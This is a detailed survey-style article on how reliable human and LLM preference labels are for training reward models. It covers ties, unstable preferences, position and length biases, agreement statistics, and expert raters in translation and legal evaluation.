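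If two models are asked for the capital of France, both will answer Paris, and a tie is the correct verdict. The tie doesn't help a leaderboard rank the models on harder questions, but it is still valid training data for a reward model, which should score the two responses equally. Developers who discard ties lose that signal and also change the mix of their data. Removing ties cuts HelpSteer2's training set by 22% and HelpSteer3's by 6%. If ties in these datasets follow the same pattern as on Arena, the remaining data has a larger share of subjective prompts, where the verdict depends more on taste.

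### Verdicts with no preference behind them

Some raters pick a winner when they have no opinion. *Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many of the labels used to train language models are of this kind, drawing on sixty years of survey research. In the 1960s the political scientist Philip Converse asked the same people the same political questions at different times, and found that on several issues their earlier and later answers were only weakly related. Later work showed that people often form a preference only when asked, from whatever considerations come to mind.

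Ghafouri and colleagues sort labels into four types, each of which calls for a different response from developers:

- A *non-attitude* is an answer from someone who has no preference and is only completing the task. Developers should exclude it or give it less weight.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater forms on the spot and might form differently next time. It carries some information, and better questions would make it more stable.
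- A *measurement artifact* comes from a failure of the task, such as a misread instruction. The remedy is to fix the task or screen the raters.
- A *genuine preference* stays the same over time and across wordings. Developers should train on it, and where people's genuine preferences conflict, they should represent the disagreement.

The first two types affect comparisons between close responses differently. Non-attitudes amount to verdicts with β = 0, which extra votes average out. Constructed preferences become a shared bias if the page layout leads every rater to notice the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues object to noise models with more parameters because a single noise term treats the two cases alike.

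Their own evidence comes from scores on a 100-point scale, not from comparisons. In PRISM, a public dataset of conversations with chatbots, they found 683 cases where one person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. The scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of them. The researchers examined 44 of these inconsistent cases in which the prompt and response were identical. They classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 at different times. Another scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model once at 87 and once at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced on one reading and evasive on the other.

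The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to labels already known to be inconsistent, so it doesn't show how common non-attitudes are in general. The classification also depended on the content being rated. An unstable score for a greeting counted as a non-attitude because people have little reason to prefer one greeting over another, and an unstable score for a controversial answer usually counted as a constructed preference.

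In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rated how harmful various prompts were, removing the raters who were least consistent across similar prompts changed the majority's verdict, harmful or not, on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average, so the less consistent raters' scores were not just random variation around a shared opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that ordinary averaging gives unstable judgments too much influence. But a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may have selected severe raters as well as thoughtful ones. The researchers leave open whether filtering produces better reward models.

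It is also uncertain how far this carries over to comparisons, because a person can use a 100-point scale erratically and still choose consistently between two responses. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters probably have stable preferences when two responses clearly differ in quality. Their argument is stronger for pairs like the two good wine-stain answers, where a rater may have had no view until the form required one.

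### Asking how strong the preference is

A form can ask how much better one response is instead of offering a tie button. HelpSteer3's raters used a scale from −3 to 3, where the sign shows which response the rater preferred and the size shows how strongly. If strength is informative, other raters should be more likely to disagree with a weak preference than with a strong one.

Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this by hiding one rater's verdict at a time and predicting its direction from the rest. They used only pairs with at least three raters, where all the remaining raters agreed on the winner. When the remaining raters' average preference strength was between 1 and 1.5, the hidden verdict agreed with them in 96.35% of 3,236 votes. When it was above 1.5, the hidden verdict agreed in all 3,929 votes.

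Weak preferences are less reproducible than strong ones, but the difference is under four percentage points. The test also leaves out the most relevant pairs, because a close pair is likely to split the remaining raters. Human raters don't usually agree exactly 100% of the time, so that rate may partly reflect how the dataset was cleaned before release. The result supports keeping the strength ratings, but it does not show that a rating of 2 means a preference twice as strong as a rating of 1.

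Developers have used such ratings in training for several years, mostly through rules of thumb. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes three. Meta's Llama 2 team required the winner's score to exceed the loser's by a margin that grew with the rated strength, from 0 for "negligibly better" to 3 for "significantly better". Others multiplied the training loss by the strength, or treated each label as a probability, such as 95% for the strongest and 65% for the weakest. In each case, developers chose the numbers by hand.

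Afsharrad and colleagues use a method called ordinal regression, which treats the quality gap between two responses, plus some noise, as a position on a line that thresholds divide into bands. The middle band is a tie, the next one on each side is a slight preference, and so on outwards. They learn the thresholds from the data, together with the reward model. With Llama 3.1 8B and HelpSteer2, this raised average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, to 84.3%, compared with 80.2% for the best of the older rules of thumb. But with two other base models trained on the same data, one of the older rules did better.

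The method also made fewer mistakes on the test than plain Bradley–Terry training (282 instead of 433), and its mistakes were less confident. When it scored the wrong response higher, the average margin was 0.5 instead of 3.8. Some of that reduction may come from a difference in scale, because the method penalizes large thresholds and so tends to keep all its scores closer together.

Allowing ties could in principle show whether a near-even split comes from close responses or poor raters, which wins and losses alone can't show. Suppose raters call a tie whenever they perceive a gap of less than 0.5 points. A sharp group with β = 4 compares two responses that are 0.1 points apart, and a poor group with β = 0.5 compares two that are 0.8 points apart. Both groups would split 60 to 40 in a forced choice. With a tie option, the sharp group calls a tie 75% of the time and the poor group only 12%.

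This works only if both groups apply the same threshold to quality. If raters instead call a tie whenever they feel unsure, the less discerning group will call just as many ties as the more discerning one. Afsharrad and colleagues define the middle label to cover both responses that are about equal and raters who can't decide. Khorasani and colleagues note that their own audit can't distinguish a gap that is larger in itself from one that is larger only relative to the noise. Separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't tell" would come closer to distinguishing them.

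### When superficial cues decide

Position is the easiest shortcut to detect, because researchers can show a judge the same pair in both orders. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), LLM judges favoured the response shown first on every criterion and in every language tested, and they gave the same verdict after a swap only 62 to 70% of the time, depending on the criterion. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that position bias is strongest when the quality gap is small.

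The direction of the bias varies even for a single judge. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini preferred the first response on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). But in *BayesJudge* (2026), where the judges compared summaries, when the same model's verdict depended on position, it favoured the second response in 273 cases and the first in 27. A fixed correction for each judge would fail on some tasks. Running every pair in both orders and counting contradictory verdicts as ties is more reliable, but requires twice as many judgments.

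Swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for the effect of length or tone, because these stay with the response. Human raters share some of these leanings. In *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, people showed almost no preference for position but leaned towards longer responses by 12.9%, compared with 17.3% for LLM judges. The longer responses may also have been better, so these figures don't show how much of the preference was a mistake.

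Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, removed that ambiguity by holding quality fixed. They wrote 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as a required number of paragraphs, and generated responses that followed every rule. They then rewrote responses to sound more assertive, long-winded or flattering without breaking any rule. Four open-weight LLM judges, told to consider only the formatting rules, compared the versions. The right answer was always a tie, but the judges declared a tie in only 2.4 to 7.3% of pairs. When the same judges scored each response separately from 1 to 7, the two scores were identical in 85 to 93% of pairs.

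In a second test, on ordinary questions from the MT-Bench benchmark, the researchers rewrote whichever response a judge had rejected. The rewriting reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two responses directly, but in only 9% when it scored them separately. The third test varied the quality gap. One response followed all three formatting rules, and the other used a more assertive tone but broke one, two or three of the rules. The tone reduced the accuracy of comparisons most when the worse response broke only one or two rules, while separate scoring remained about as accurate as before. This is the clearest evidence that superficial cues have more influence when two responses are close in quality.

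Separate scoring can also hide small differences that matter, a weakness these tests don't expose. A seven-point scale is coarse, so two responses that follow every rule can both get a 7 whatever their other differences. *The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) found that separate scores did better than comparisons on misleading pairs but worse on ordinary ones. On 319 pairs built to mislead, in which the worse response looked more polished but did not follow the instruction, GPT-3.5 chose correctly 52% of the time with separate scores and 36% with comparisons. On 1,131 ordinary pairs from MT-Bench, its comparisons matched human verdicts 61% of the time and its separate scores 52%. GPT-4o's comparisons had a larger advantage on the ordinary pairs, 69% to 52%.

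Human experts also seem to do better with comparisons than with scores when nobody is trying to mislead them. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, painting experts' rankings agreed more closely when built from their comparisons than from their scores (coefficient of concordance 0.80 versus 0.70, where 1 means identical rankings). The closer agreement could still come from a shared taste for something superficial.

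Jeong and colleagues also read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts on the misleading pairs. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the worse response but still picked it. This suggests that the judges often failed to use this information when comparing the two responses. The researchers therefore had the judge assess each response separately in writing before comparing them, which raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on these pairs from 36% to 54%. GPT-4o's accuracy stayed at 86%. It had less to gain because its comparisons were only two percentage points less accurate than its separate scores. These results come from pairs in which a careful reader could find the flaw.

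## How far agreement falls between strong responses

When researchers plant a flaw in one response, they know which response is better. There is no known correct verdict for two good research reports, so studies of strong responses usually measure the agreement rate instead, which is the share of pairs on which two raters give the same verdict. If responses are harder to tell apart when they are closer in quality, agreement should fall.

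### Distinct systems and close ones

Early evidence came from Meta, which asked raters how strongly they preferred one response over the other. *Llama 2* (2023) reported that Meta's reward models were most accurate on pairs marked "significantly better" and gradually less accurate as the responses became more similar. The raters may have made more errors on close pairs, or the reward models may have been weaker there. More recent studies compare people's judgments with each other, without a reward model.

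In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had five experts read reports that six AI research systems wrote to answer computer science questions. Experts ranked three reports at a time, with ties allowed, and took 45 to 50 minutes per set. Two experts judged every set, which gave 600 pairs. An LLM judge scored each report separately for relevance, coverage and citations, and the team compared the scores to get verdicts, treating small differences as ties.

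| Systems compared | Agreement between experts | Agreement of experts with the LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Two most distinct | 73.1% | 83.7% |
| Three distinct | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Three best | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| Two best | 55.3% | 43.4% |

Agreement with the judge was 40 points lower for the two best systems than for the two most distinct, far more than chance would explain. The 18-point fall among the experts is less certain. With about 40 pairs of reports for each of the 15 pairings of the six systems, a difference of this size would arise by chance nearly one time in ten. The team also chose the "most distinct" systems from a ranking based on the same experts' verdicts, which favours high agreement for that pairing.

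The experts agreed about as often on the two best systems as on all six together, so the unusual result is the high agreement on the easy pairing, not the level of agreement at the top. The second-best system was a smaller model fine-tuned on questions and answers from a production research system in the same family as the best one, so the two systems' reports may have been similar in content and style as well as quality. The results fit the Bradley–Terry prediction that a small gap makes verdicts less consistent, but they can't show whether high quality has an effect of its own, because Hwang and colleagues did not compare the two best systems with two equally close weak ones.

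Other researchers have sorted individual pairs, rather than whole systems, by how far apart the two responses are. In *ReFigBench* (2026), AI systems rebuilt scientific figures as editable slides, and an automated judge scored the results. When the two scores were less than 2 points apart, the judge agreed 46.7% of the time with people who picked a winner. Agreement was 58.2% for differences of 2 to 5 points and 87.0% for those above 10. Because these differences come from the judge's own scores, the figures mainly show that small differences in its scores are a poor guide to which result people prefer.

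In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) used school texts that people had already ranked or scored, and had several LLM judges compare each pair in both orders. On texts rated for readability, GPT-5.4-mini chose the same text in both orders for 96% of pairs in the quarter with the widest rating gaps, and for 66% in the quarter with the narrowest. A judge's consistency on pairs with wide gaps was a good predictor of how well it reproduced the human ranking (correlation 0.90), but its consistency on close pairs was not (0.25, from 12 combinations of judge and text collection).

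Brocai and Becker argue that disagreement on close pairs is a poor reason to reject a judge. That holds for ranking texts that vary widely in quality, where an error between neighbours hardly affects the order. Their argument is less reassuring for a developer choosing among several excellent responses, and they accept that close pairs will matter more as systems improve. They also write that, to their knowledge, nobody has systematically studied how well disagreement between people tracks the gap in quality between two texts.

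There is indirect evidence that agreement between raters tracks the strength of their preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement as a measure of preference strength when training a reward model on the public MultiPref dataset. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by 3.0 percentage points over ordinary Bradley–Terry training, and matched the ordinary method's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Response times, which were very informative for the rotated bars, did not help here. The raters also had to answer other questions about each pair, which may have hidden any link between response time and preference strength.

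### What counts as agreement

In their main figures, Hwang and colleagues counted it as a disagreement when one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner. They write in a footnote that half credit for these cases would raise overall agreement from 55.0% to 82.9%. But even if every disagreement were of this kind, half credit would raise agreement only to 77.5%. The 82.9% figure is consistent with full credit. If they gave full credit, one expert called a tie and the other picked a winner on 27.9% of pairs, the experts picked opposite winners on only 17.1%, and half credit would raise agreement to about 69%.

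People comparing research ideas in *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) showed the same pattern more strongly. They gave exactly the same verdict on 44.0% of comparisons but avoided contradicting each other on 90.0%. The 90.0% is less impressive than it sounds, because two raters who picked A, B or a tie at random, each a third of the time, would avoid contradiction on 78% of pairs and agree exactly on 33%.

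These choices make agreement rates hard to compare across studies. *Whose Gold?* (2026) reports that the two experts assigned to each pair in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time, but they used a five-point scale, which offers more ways to disagree than a choice between two responses.

A larger study of research reports allowed no ties. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) generated several reports for each question and kept only the two best. At least three of 16 experts then judged each of the 5,651 pairs. Two experts judging the same pair agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of pairs.

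This is 16 points above the overall figure from Hwang and colleagues, although every pair had passed a quality filter. Much of the difference could come from how ties were counted. If the experts in the smaller study had flipped a coin whenever they wanted to call a tie, they would have agreed on up to 69% of pairs. Lv and colleagues also trained their experts on practice pairs and told them which qualities to put first when the reports had different strengths, which probably made them agree more often.

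### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement is easy to measure, but developers care more about how often a rater picks the better response. Suppose two raters each do so with probability q, independently of one another, and neither can call a tie. They agree if both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate A is:

A = q² + (1 − q)²

Solving for q gives q = ½[1 + √(2A − 1)], assuming raters are right more often than wrong. An agreement rate of 71.4% then implies that each expert was right about 83% of the time. The agreement rates of 80% and 65% in the OpenAI summarization project would correspond to accuracies of 89% and 77%.

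Agreement (A) approaches chance faster than accuracy (q) does, because 2A − 1 equals (2q − 1)². Raters who are right 60% of the time agree on only 52% of pairs. For the two good wine-stain answers, where a rater is right 55% of the time, agreement would be 50.5%. A study would need nearly 80,000 such pairs to have an 80% chance of distinguishing that rate from coin flipping at the 5% significance level. Raters may therefore be seeing a small real difference even when agreement is near 50%.

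The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard, which is unlikely for thousands of questions on different topics. If every expert instead chose correctly on the clearest 42.8% of the report pairs and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 71.4% of the time, but their average accuracy would also be 71.4%, not 83%. Other mixes of difficulty that produce the same agreement give an average accuracy between these two figures, as long as the experts do no worse than chance on any pair.

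The difference matters because Lv and colleagues treat 71.4% as a practical upper bound for models trained on their labels. They labeled each pair with the majority verdict of three experts. If the experts guessed on 57.2% of pairs, the bound is right, because no model can predict random guesses. But if every pair was equally hard, the majority would be right 92% of the time, and a perfect judge would match the labels that often. The best automatic scorer in the study matched 65.7% of the labels, which is six points below the limit in the first case and 26 points below it in the second. GPT-5, comparing the reports directly, matched 59.9%.

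The share of unanimous verdicts doesn't show whether all pairs are equally hard or are a mixture of clear cases and coin flips. Three experts choosing between two options either all agree or split two to one, so the agreement rate already determines that share. A fourth expert would help, because two-to-two splits would occur on about 12% of pairs if all were equally hard and on about 21% if they were a mixture.

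The conversion also fails if raters share errors. A group that always picked the longer response would agree on every pair, whatever its accuracy. In *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) had two people and five language models label what later research had done with 90 scientific questions. They assigned categories rather than comparing responses. The two people had a kappa of 0.17, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The frontier models had a kappa of 0.60 with one another, but no model's kappa with the professional annotator exceeded 0.26. Mao concludes that agreement between models would have made the labels look about three times as reliable as they were.

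Unequal accuracy is a milder problem. A rater who is right 95% of the time and one who is right 74% of the time would also agree on about 71% of pairs. The most basic assumption is that one response is better for everyone. If two raters want different things, they can disagree without either being wrong.

### Three sources of disagreement

Raters disagree for at least three reasons. A rater may pick the other response on another day. Two raters may have stable but different tastes, for example if one wants thorough citations and the other wants a direct answer. Or one or both may have missed a difference they would have cared about, such as a false claim in the fourth paragraph.

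Repeated labels can separate inconsistency from taste. Researchers show a rater the same pair again after a delay, with the earlier verdict hidden and preferably with the order reversed. Let S be the share of pairs on which raters repeat their earlier verdict, and c the share on which two raters have the same settled preference. If slips are independent and equally common on every pair, then:

A = cS + (1 − c)(1 − S)

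The first term covers pairs on which the two raters want the same response. The second covers pairs on which they want different responses, but one of them slips and their verdicts match. Suppose raters agree with each other 60% of the time. If they agree with themselves 60% of the time, c is 100%, and the disagreement comes entirely from inconsistency. If they agree with themselves 90% of the time, c is 62.5%, and most of the disagreement comes from differing preferences.

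*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how consistently people choose between two answers from the same recent model. Participants compared answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, where only one answer in each pair drew on notes about the participant. Ten people judged 75 pairs again three days later and preferred the same answer in 68.0% of them. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer much better, and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

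The sample is small, so the difference between strong and slight preferences could be chance. Participants could also switch to "about the same", which lowers the figures. Even so, they agreed with themselves slightly less often than the experts in the study by Lv and colleagues agreed with each other. People's inconsistency with themselves can therefore, on its own, produce as much disagreement as that study found, though the tasks were too different to show that it caused the disagreement there.

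Raters were steadier in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), where people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again in reverse order, their rating never changed by more than one point. Agreement between people was much weaker, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.606 for similarity of form and 0.329 for similarity of meaning. Like kappa, alpha is 0 at chance and 1 for perfect agreement, but it can handle more than two raters. These people seem to have had stable but different ideas of what makes two texts alike. Their preferences between texts may be less stable.

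Having raters repeat a comparison can't show whether they missed a difference. A rater who misses a false claim may guess each time, which looks like inconsistency, or prefer the better-written response each time, which looks like taste. Several raters who miss it may even agree with each other. To find these cases, researchers need an outside check or a second round in which they point out the difference and ask again. If the verdicts then converge, the raters had missed something they cared about; if they stay split, taste is the likelier explanation. Hwang and colleagues tried a version of this second round when they showed experts the judge's reasons for disputed passages.

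Without repeat judgments, researchers have to rely on weaker evidence. In the study by Lv and colleagues, kappa was 0.503 on law and regulation and 0.348 on the arts, which is consistent with taste mattering more in the arts. But legal reports also contain more claims that a reader can check, so agreement could be higher there because differences are easier to detect. Few public datasets provide better evidence. In PRISM, for example, only one participant judged each conversation, so *Whose Gold?* could not use it to measure disagreement.

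### Testing whether story readers differed in taste

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) attributes very low agreement among its readers to differences in taste. Seven English and psychology students each read 60 pairs of stories of about 500 words. Forty pairs compared GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o, and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. GPT-5 and R1 are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. For each pair, the students chose the better story on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. They could not choose a tie.

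The average alpha over the six questions was 0.070. For overall preference, alpha was 0.038, and two readers agreed on 51.9% of pairs on average. If one story in each of the 60 pairs was better and all the pairs were equally hard, this agreement would mean that readers picked the better story about 60% of the time. But seven people choosing at random would reach at least 51.9% agreement about one time in eleven, so the overall verdicts may not reflect any shared preference.

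An earlier study of the same five qualities found more agreement. Averages over five readers had a reliability of 0.60, on a scale where 1 means no reader noise, compared with about 0.27 in the new study. The earlier stories ranged from human writing to weak models' output, so the gaps in quality were probably larger. This supports the view that readers agree less when stories are close in quality, but the earlier readers also gave scores instead of choosing between two stories, so the comparison is imperfect.

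The research team gives several reasons to think that the students differed in taste and were not guessing. The students worked at a steady pace. For six of the seven, overall preference closely followed at least one of the five qualities, though the quality varied by student. All seven also agreed on the overall winner in three pairs, which the team takes as a sign that they could recognize a clear difference.

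The last argument is weak. Seven coin flips all match one time in 64, so chance alone would produce about one unanimous pair in 60, and three or more about 7% of the time. The link between overall preference and particular qualities doesn't rule out guessing either, because each reader answered all six questions on the same page. A reader who picked a favourite arbitrarily and then filled in the other answers to match would show the same link.

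The students' general leanings are better evidence. One student preferred the reasoning model's story in 80% of pairs, far more than guessing could explain, and another did so in only 36.7%. Agreement on empathy was also well above chance, at 59.2%, so the students were not guessing throughout. But a general leaning doesn't explain why a student chose the reasoning model's story in one pair and its rival's in the next. Those choices could reflect taste, inconsistency or something the student overlooked.

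No student read the same story twice, so the study can't separate these explanations. If the students would have repeated 90% of their overall verdicts, the formula above implies that two students had the same settled preference on 52% of pairs, and differences in taste would account for nearly all the disagreement. If they would have repeated only 52%, they could all have had the same taste but applied it very inconsistently. At the 68% repeat rate found among the ChatGPT users, two students' settled preferences would match on about 55% of pairs. The team's explanation is plausible unless the students were much less consistent than those users, which is possible because the stories were close and the students had no way to indicate that.

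The study's LLM judge showed almost none of this disagreement. It preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while that model received 55.2% of the human votes. In the DeepSeek pairs, the judge chose R1 95% of the time, while the students chose it 42.9% of the time. The judge combined five setups, and each favoured the reasoning models in at least 87% of the comparisons where it picked a winner. Their agreement is only weak evidence that the judge was right, because three of the five used the same Llama model.

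The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, which may explain part of its preference for GPT-5. Sentence length can't explain its preference for R1, whose sentences were about as long as V3's. In one of the three pairs on which all seven students agreed, they chose V3's story and the judge chose R1's.

The research team had checked the judge on the stories from the earlier study, where its scores correlated with human ratings at 0.644. On the closer pairs, the judge still disagreed sharply with human preferences, even though it scored each story separately, a method that had resisted superficial cues in the tests by Tripathi and colleagues.

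## What expert raters add

Developers who suspect that their raters are missing differences between strong responses can hire experts. An engineer may notice a wrong load figure in a report that looks flawless to other raters. Because experts can better distinguish between such responses, each preference is better evidence of which response is better. But training also gives people firm opinions about how work should be done. One engineer may insist on a full derivation and another on a one-page answer, and both may be more consistent in their preference than a layperson would be.

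An agreement rate can't distinguish these effects. Two raters agree at a rate of A = cS + (1 − c)(1 − S), where S is how often raters repeat their own verdicts and c is how often the two have the same settled preference. If laypeople repeat 70% of their verdicts and share a preference on 90% of pairs, two of them will agree 66% of the time. So will two experts who repeat 90% of their verdicts but share a preference on only 70% of pairs. To find out what expertise adds, researchers need a comparison group of non-experts and some outside evidence about which response is better, but few studies have both.

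### Translators and crowd workers

The longest record comes from machine translation, where researchers have compared strong systems with human professionals for years. In 2018 a Microsoft team reported that its Chinese-to-English system had reached parity with human translators, based on ratings by bilingual crowd workers. Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) re-evaluated some of the same material in *Attaining the Unattainable?*. Two professional translators and three bilingual researchers with no translation qualifications each ranked three translations, one by a human, one by Microsoft's system and one by Google's, with ties allowed.

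On news originally written in Chinese, the professionals agreed with each other more than the researchers did (kappa of 0.254 versus 0.130). They also separated the two best translations more clearly. On the scale the team fitted to the rankings, the human translation led Microsoft's by 1.05 points among the professionals and 0.38 among the researchers. The lead was statistically significant only among the professionals.

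The professionals' advantage was smaller on the easier comparison. Microsoft led Google by 4.66 points in the professionals' judgments and 3.21 in the researchers', a ratio of about 1.5. The human translation's lead over Microsoft's was 2.7 times as large in the professionals' judgments as in the researchers'. A uniformly higher β would have increased both leads by the same factor, so the professionals may have noticed faults in Microsoft's translations that the researchers missed altogether. With only five raters, though, both ratios are rough.

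*Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) reports a much larger test on translations from the 2020 Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which ranks systems every year. In WMT's own Chinese-to-English ranking, crowd workers had put a human translation last of nine. Professional translators who marked every error put it second of ten, behind only another human translation. Across all the systems, the two rankings were negatively correlated.

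Marking errors is a different task from giving an overall score, so the change of method could have caused some of this. To check, the team had both crowd workers and professionals score English-to-German translations on the same seven-point scale. The 276 crowd workers' average scores for the ten sets of translations ranged from 4.85 to 5.31. The six professionals' averages ranged from 3.32 to 5.16, a spread four times as wide, and their ranking of the sets largely matched the one from error marking.

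One of the ten sets was a human translation that linguists had reworded as freely as they could. The professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation, while the crowd workers ranked it fifth. The original campaign had ranked it last. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations that are easy to check. *Audio-Based Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Machine Translation Quality* (2025) found the same tendency in crowd workers' judgments of translations from 2022, and notes that WMT has since moved to professional translators.

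Later results count against the possibility that professional translators simply favour their own profession. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) re-examined the WMT campaigns that used the same style of error marking. The human translation ranked first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, but in 2024 the best system beat it in all three pairs. Human translations also vary a good deal in quality, and in one of the 2023 pairs the human translation came twelfth of 16. Some of the 2024 losses may therefore reflect weak human translations as well as strong systems.

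### Finding more errors in better translations

As translations improve, their remaining errors become harder to find. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) re-examined the English-to-Russian translations from the seven best systems in the 2024 campaign, along with the human translation. Thirteen professional linguists followed a new procedure with finer grades of severity. A control group of Russian speakers with advanced English, who were not required to have a translation background, followed nearly the same procedure as the original campaign.

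| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors found per passage | Groups of systems told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original campaign | 34 seconds | 0.65 | 4 |
| Control group | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 | 5 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 | 8 |

The last column shows how many significantly different groups the eight systems fell into when compared by weighted error total. The linguists distinguished all eight. Popov and colleagues credit both the raters' qualifications and the time they took. Most of the increase in errors found was between the original raters and the control group, who spent over four times as long on each passage. The linguists had even more time and used a different procedure. No group of experts worked at the original speed, so the study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from expertise and how much from extra time.

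The overlap between the errors each group marked suggests that their standards differed too. The linguists marked 90% of the errors that the original raters had marked, as one would expect if they noticed everything the original raters did and more. But they marked only 65% of the errors that the control group marked, so they either missed the rest or didn't consider them errors.

Two experts who noticed the same errors could still disagree about which translation is better, because they might weigh each kind of error differently. The linguists scored the best machine translation higher than the human one for accuracy (83.7 against 80.8) but lower for fluency (84.1 against 87.1). The human translation came first by less than a tenth of a point when the two scores were averaged, but third by the weighted error count.

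### Lawyers comparing legal work

Law is a harder test because there is no universally accepted way to count the errors in a memo. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising lawyers to judge AI-written answers to 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting a closing checklist or finding weaknesses in an opponent's motion. The lawyers had 3 to 35 years of experience, with a median of 10.

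Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the answers. The team created three levels of quality by instructing it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on six qualities, including precision, completeness and handling of ambiguity. They deliberately kept the levels close. GPT-5.4 identified the better of two neighbouring levels only 67 to 69% of the time, whereas an LLM judge had identified the differences produced by other methods up to 90% of the time. For each task and level the model wrote 50 versions, so two lawyers rarely saw the same text.

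On some tasks, a lawyer compared the three answers in pairs and could not call a tie. On others, the lawyer scored each answer with a rubric, a list of criteria and their point values that experts had written for that task. The lawyers chose the intended better answer in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. Their rubric scores put that answer ahead only 54.2% of the time, counting equal scores as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a comparison and 4.7 minutes for a rubric score.

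The gap widened when the team pooled the lawyers' judgments to rank the three levels within each task. Rankings from comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, and rankings from rubrics 0.150. The first figure owes much to pooling. Each pair of levels received about 17 verdicts per task, and a majority of 17 independent raters who are each right 66.9% of the time would be right about 93% of the time. The pooled results for each pair of levels fit this estimate:

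| Levels compared | Tasks in the intended order, comparisons | Tasks in the intended order, rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Good over intermediate | 93.3% | 60.0% |
| Excellent over good | 83.3% | 53.3% |
| Excellent over intermediate | 96.7% | 56.7% |

The comparisons did somewhat worse on the two best levels than on the two lower ones, but the difference is three tasks out of 30, which could easily be chance.

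The rubrics did badly because most of their criteria didn't distinguish the answers. When excellent and good answers were compared on each criterion, they received the same points about three quarters of the time. The excellent answer scored higher in 13.3% of comparisons and lower in 11.1%. The rubrics weren't written to detect these particular differences, so other rubrics might do better. Rubrics also show why one answer scored higher, which a preference alone can't.

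Painting experts also did better with comparisons than with scores. Zhao and colleagues had the experts sort works into high, medium and low tiers by discussion. Rankings from the experts' comparisons correctly separated sets of three works, one from each tier, 92% of the time, against 86% for rankings from their scores. The experts had made about twelve times as many comparisons as scores, but comparisons still did better when the team used equal numbers of each.

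Agreement among the lawyers was modest. In 66.2% of cases, a lawyer's verdict matched the majority verdict of colleagues who judged the same two levels on the same task. Two lawyers agreed 55.3% of the time, close to the 55.7% expected from independent raters who each match the intended order 66.9% of the time. The lawyers therefore show little sign of shared preferences that run against the intended order on particular tasks. They might have agreed more often if they had read identical answers.

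### How much of the lawyers' preference was for length

The excellent answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers for 300 comparisons with the length difference reversed. They kept the excellent answer and had the model rewrite the weaker one, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same amount. The lawyers had chosen the excellent answer in 70.3% of the original pairs, but chose it in only 43.7% of the reversed ones.

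To estimate the contribution of length, the team assumed that being longer helps an answer as much as being shorter hurts it. Let L be the percentage points that length adds and Q the points that everything else adds. Then 50 + Q + L = 70.3 and 50 + Q − L = 43.7, so L is 13.3 and Q is 7.0. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 20.3-point advantage over chance, and everything else accounts for about 34% (95% confidence interval 6 to 57%).

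This doesn't prove that 66% of the preference was bias. A longer legal memo may cover exceptions that a shorter one leaves out, and the model may have added useful analysis when it lengthened the weaker answers. But the size of the length difference mattered little in the original pairs. The lawyers chose the better answer 64.0% of the time when the difference was under about 340 words and 65.7% when it was over 960. If they had been rewarding the extra analysis, they should have favored the better answer more often as the difference grew. They may have responded mainly to which answer was longer, perhaps as a quick sign of thoroughness.

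Answer length also makes it hard to compare the lawyers with LLM judges. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the intended better answer in 89.0% of comparisons and GPT-5.4 in 59.9%, but a program that always chose the longer answer would have scored 99.3%. How often a rater chose the intended answer is therefore a poor measure of legal judgment unless the two answers are about the same length. The study also had no raters without legal training, so it can't show how much the lawyers' expertise contributed.

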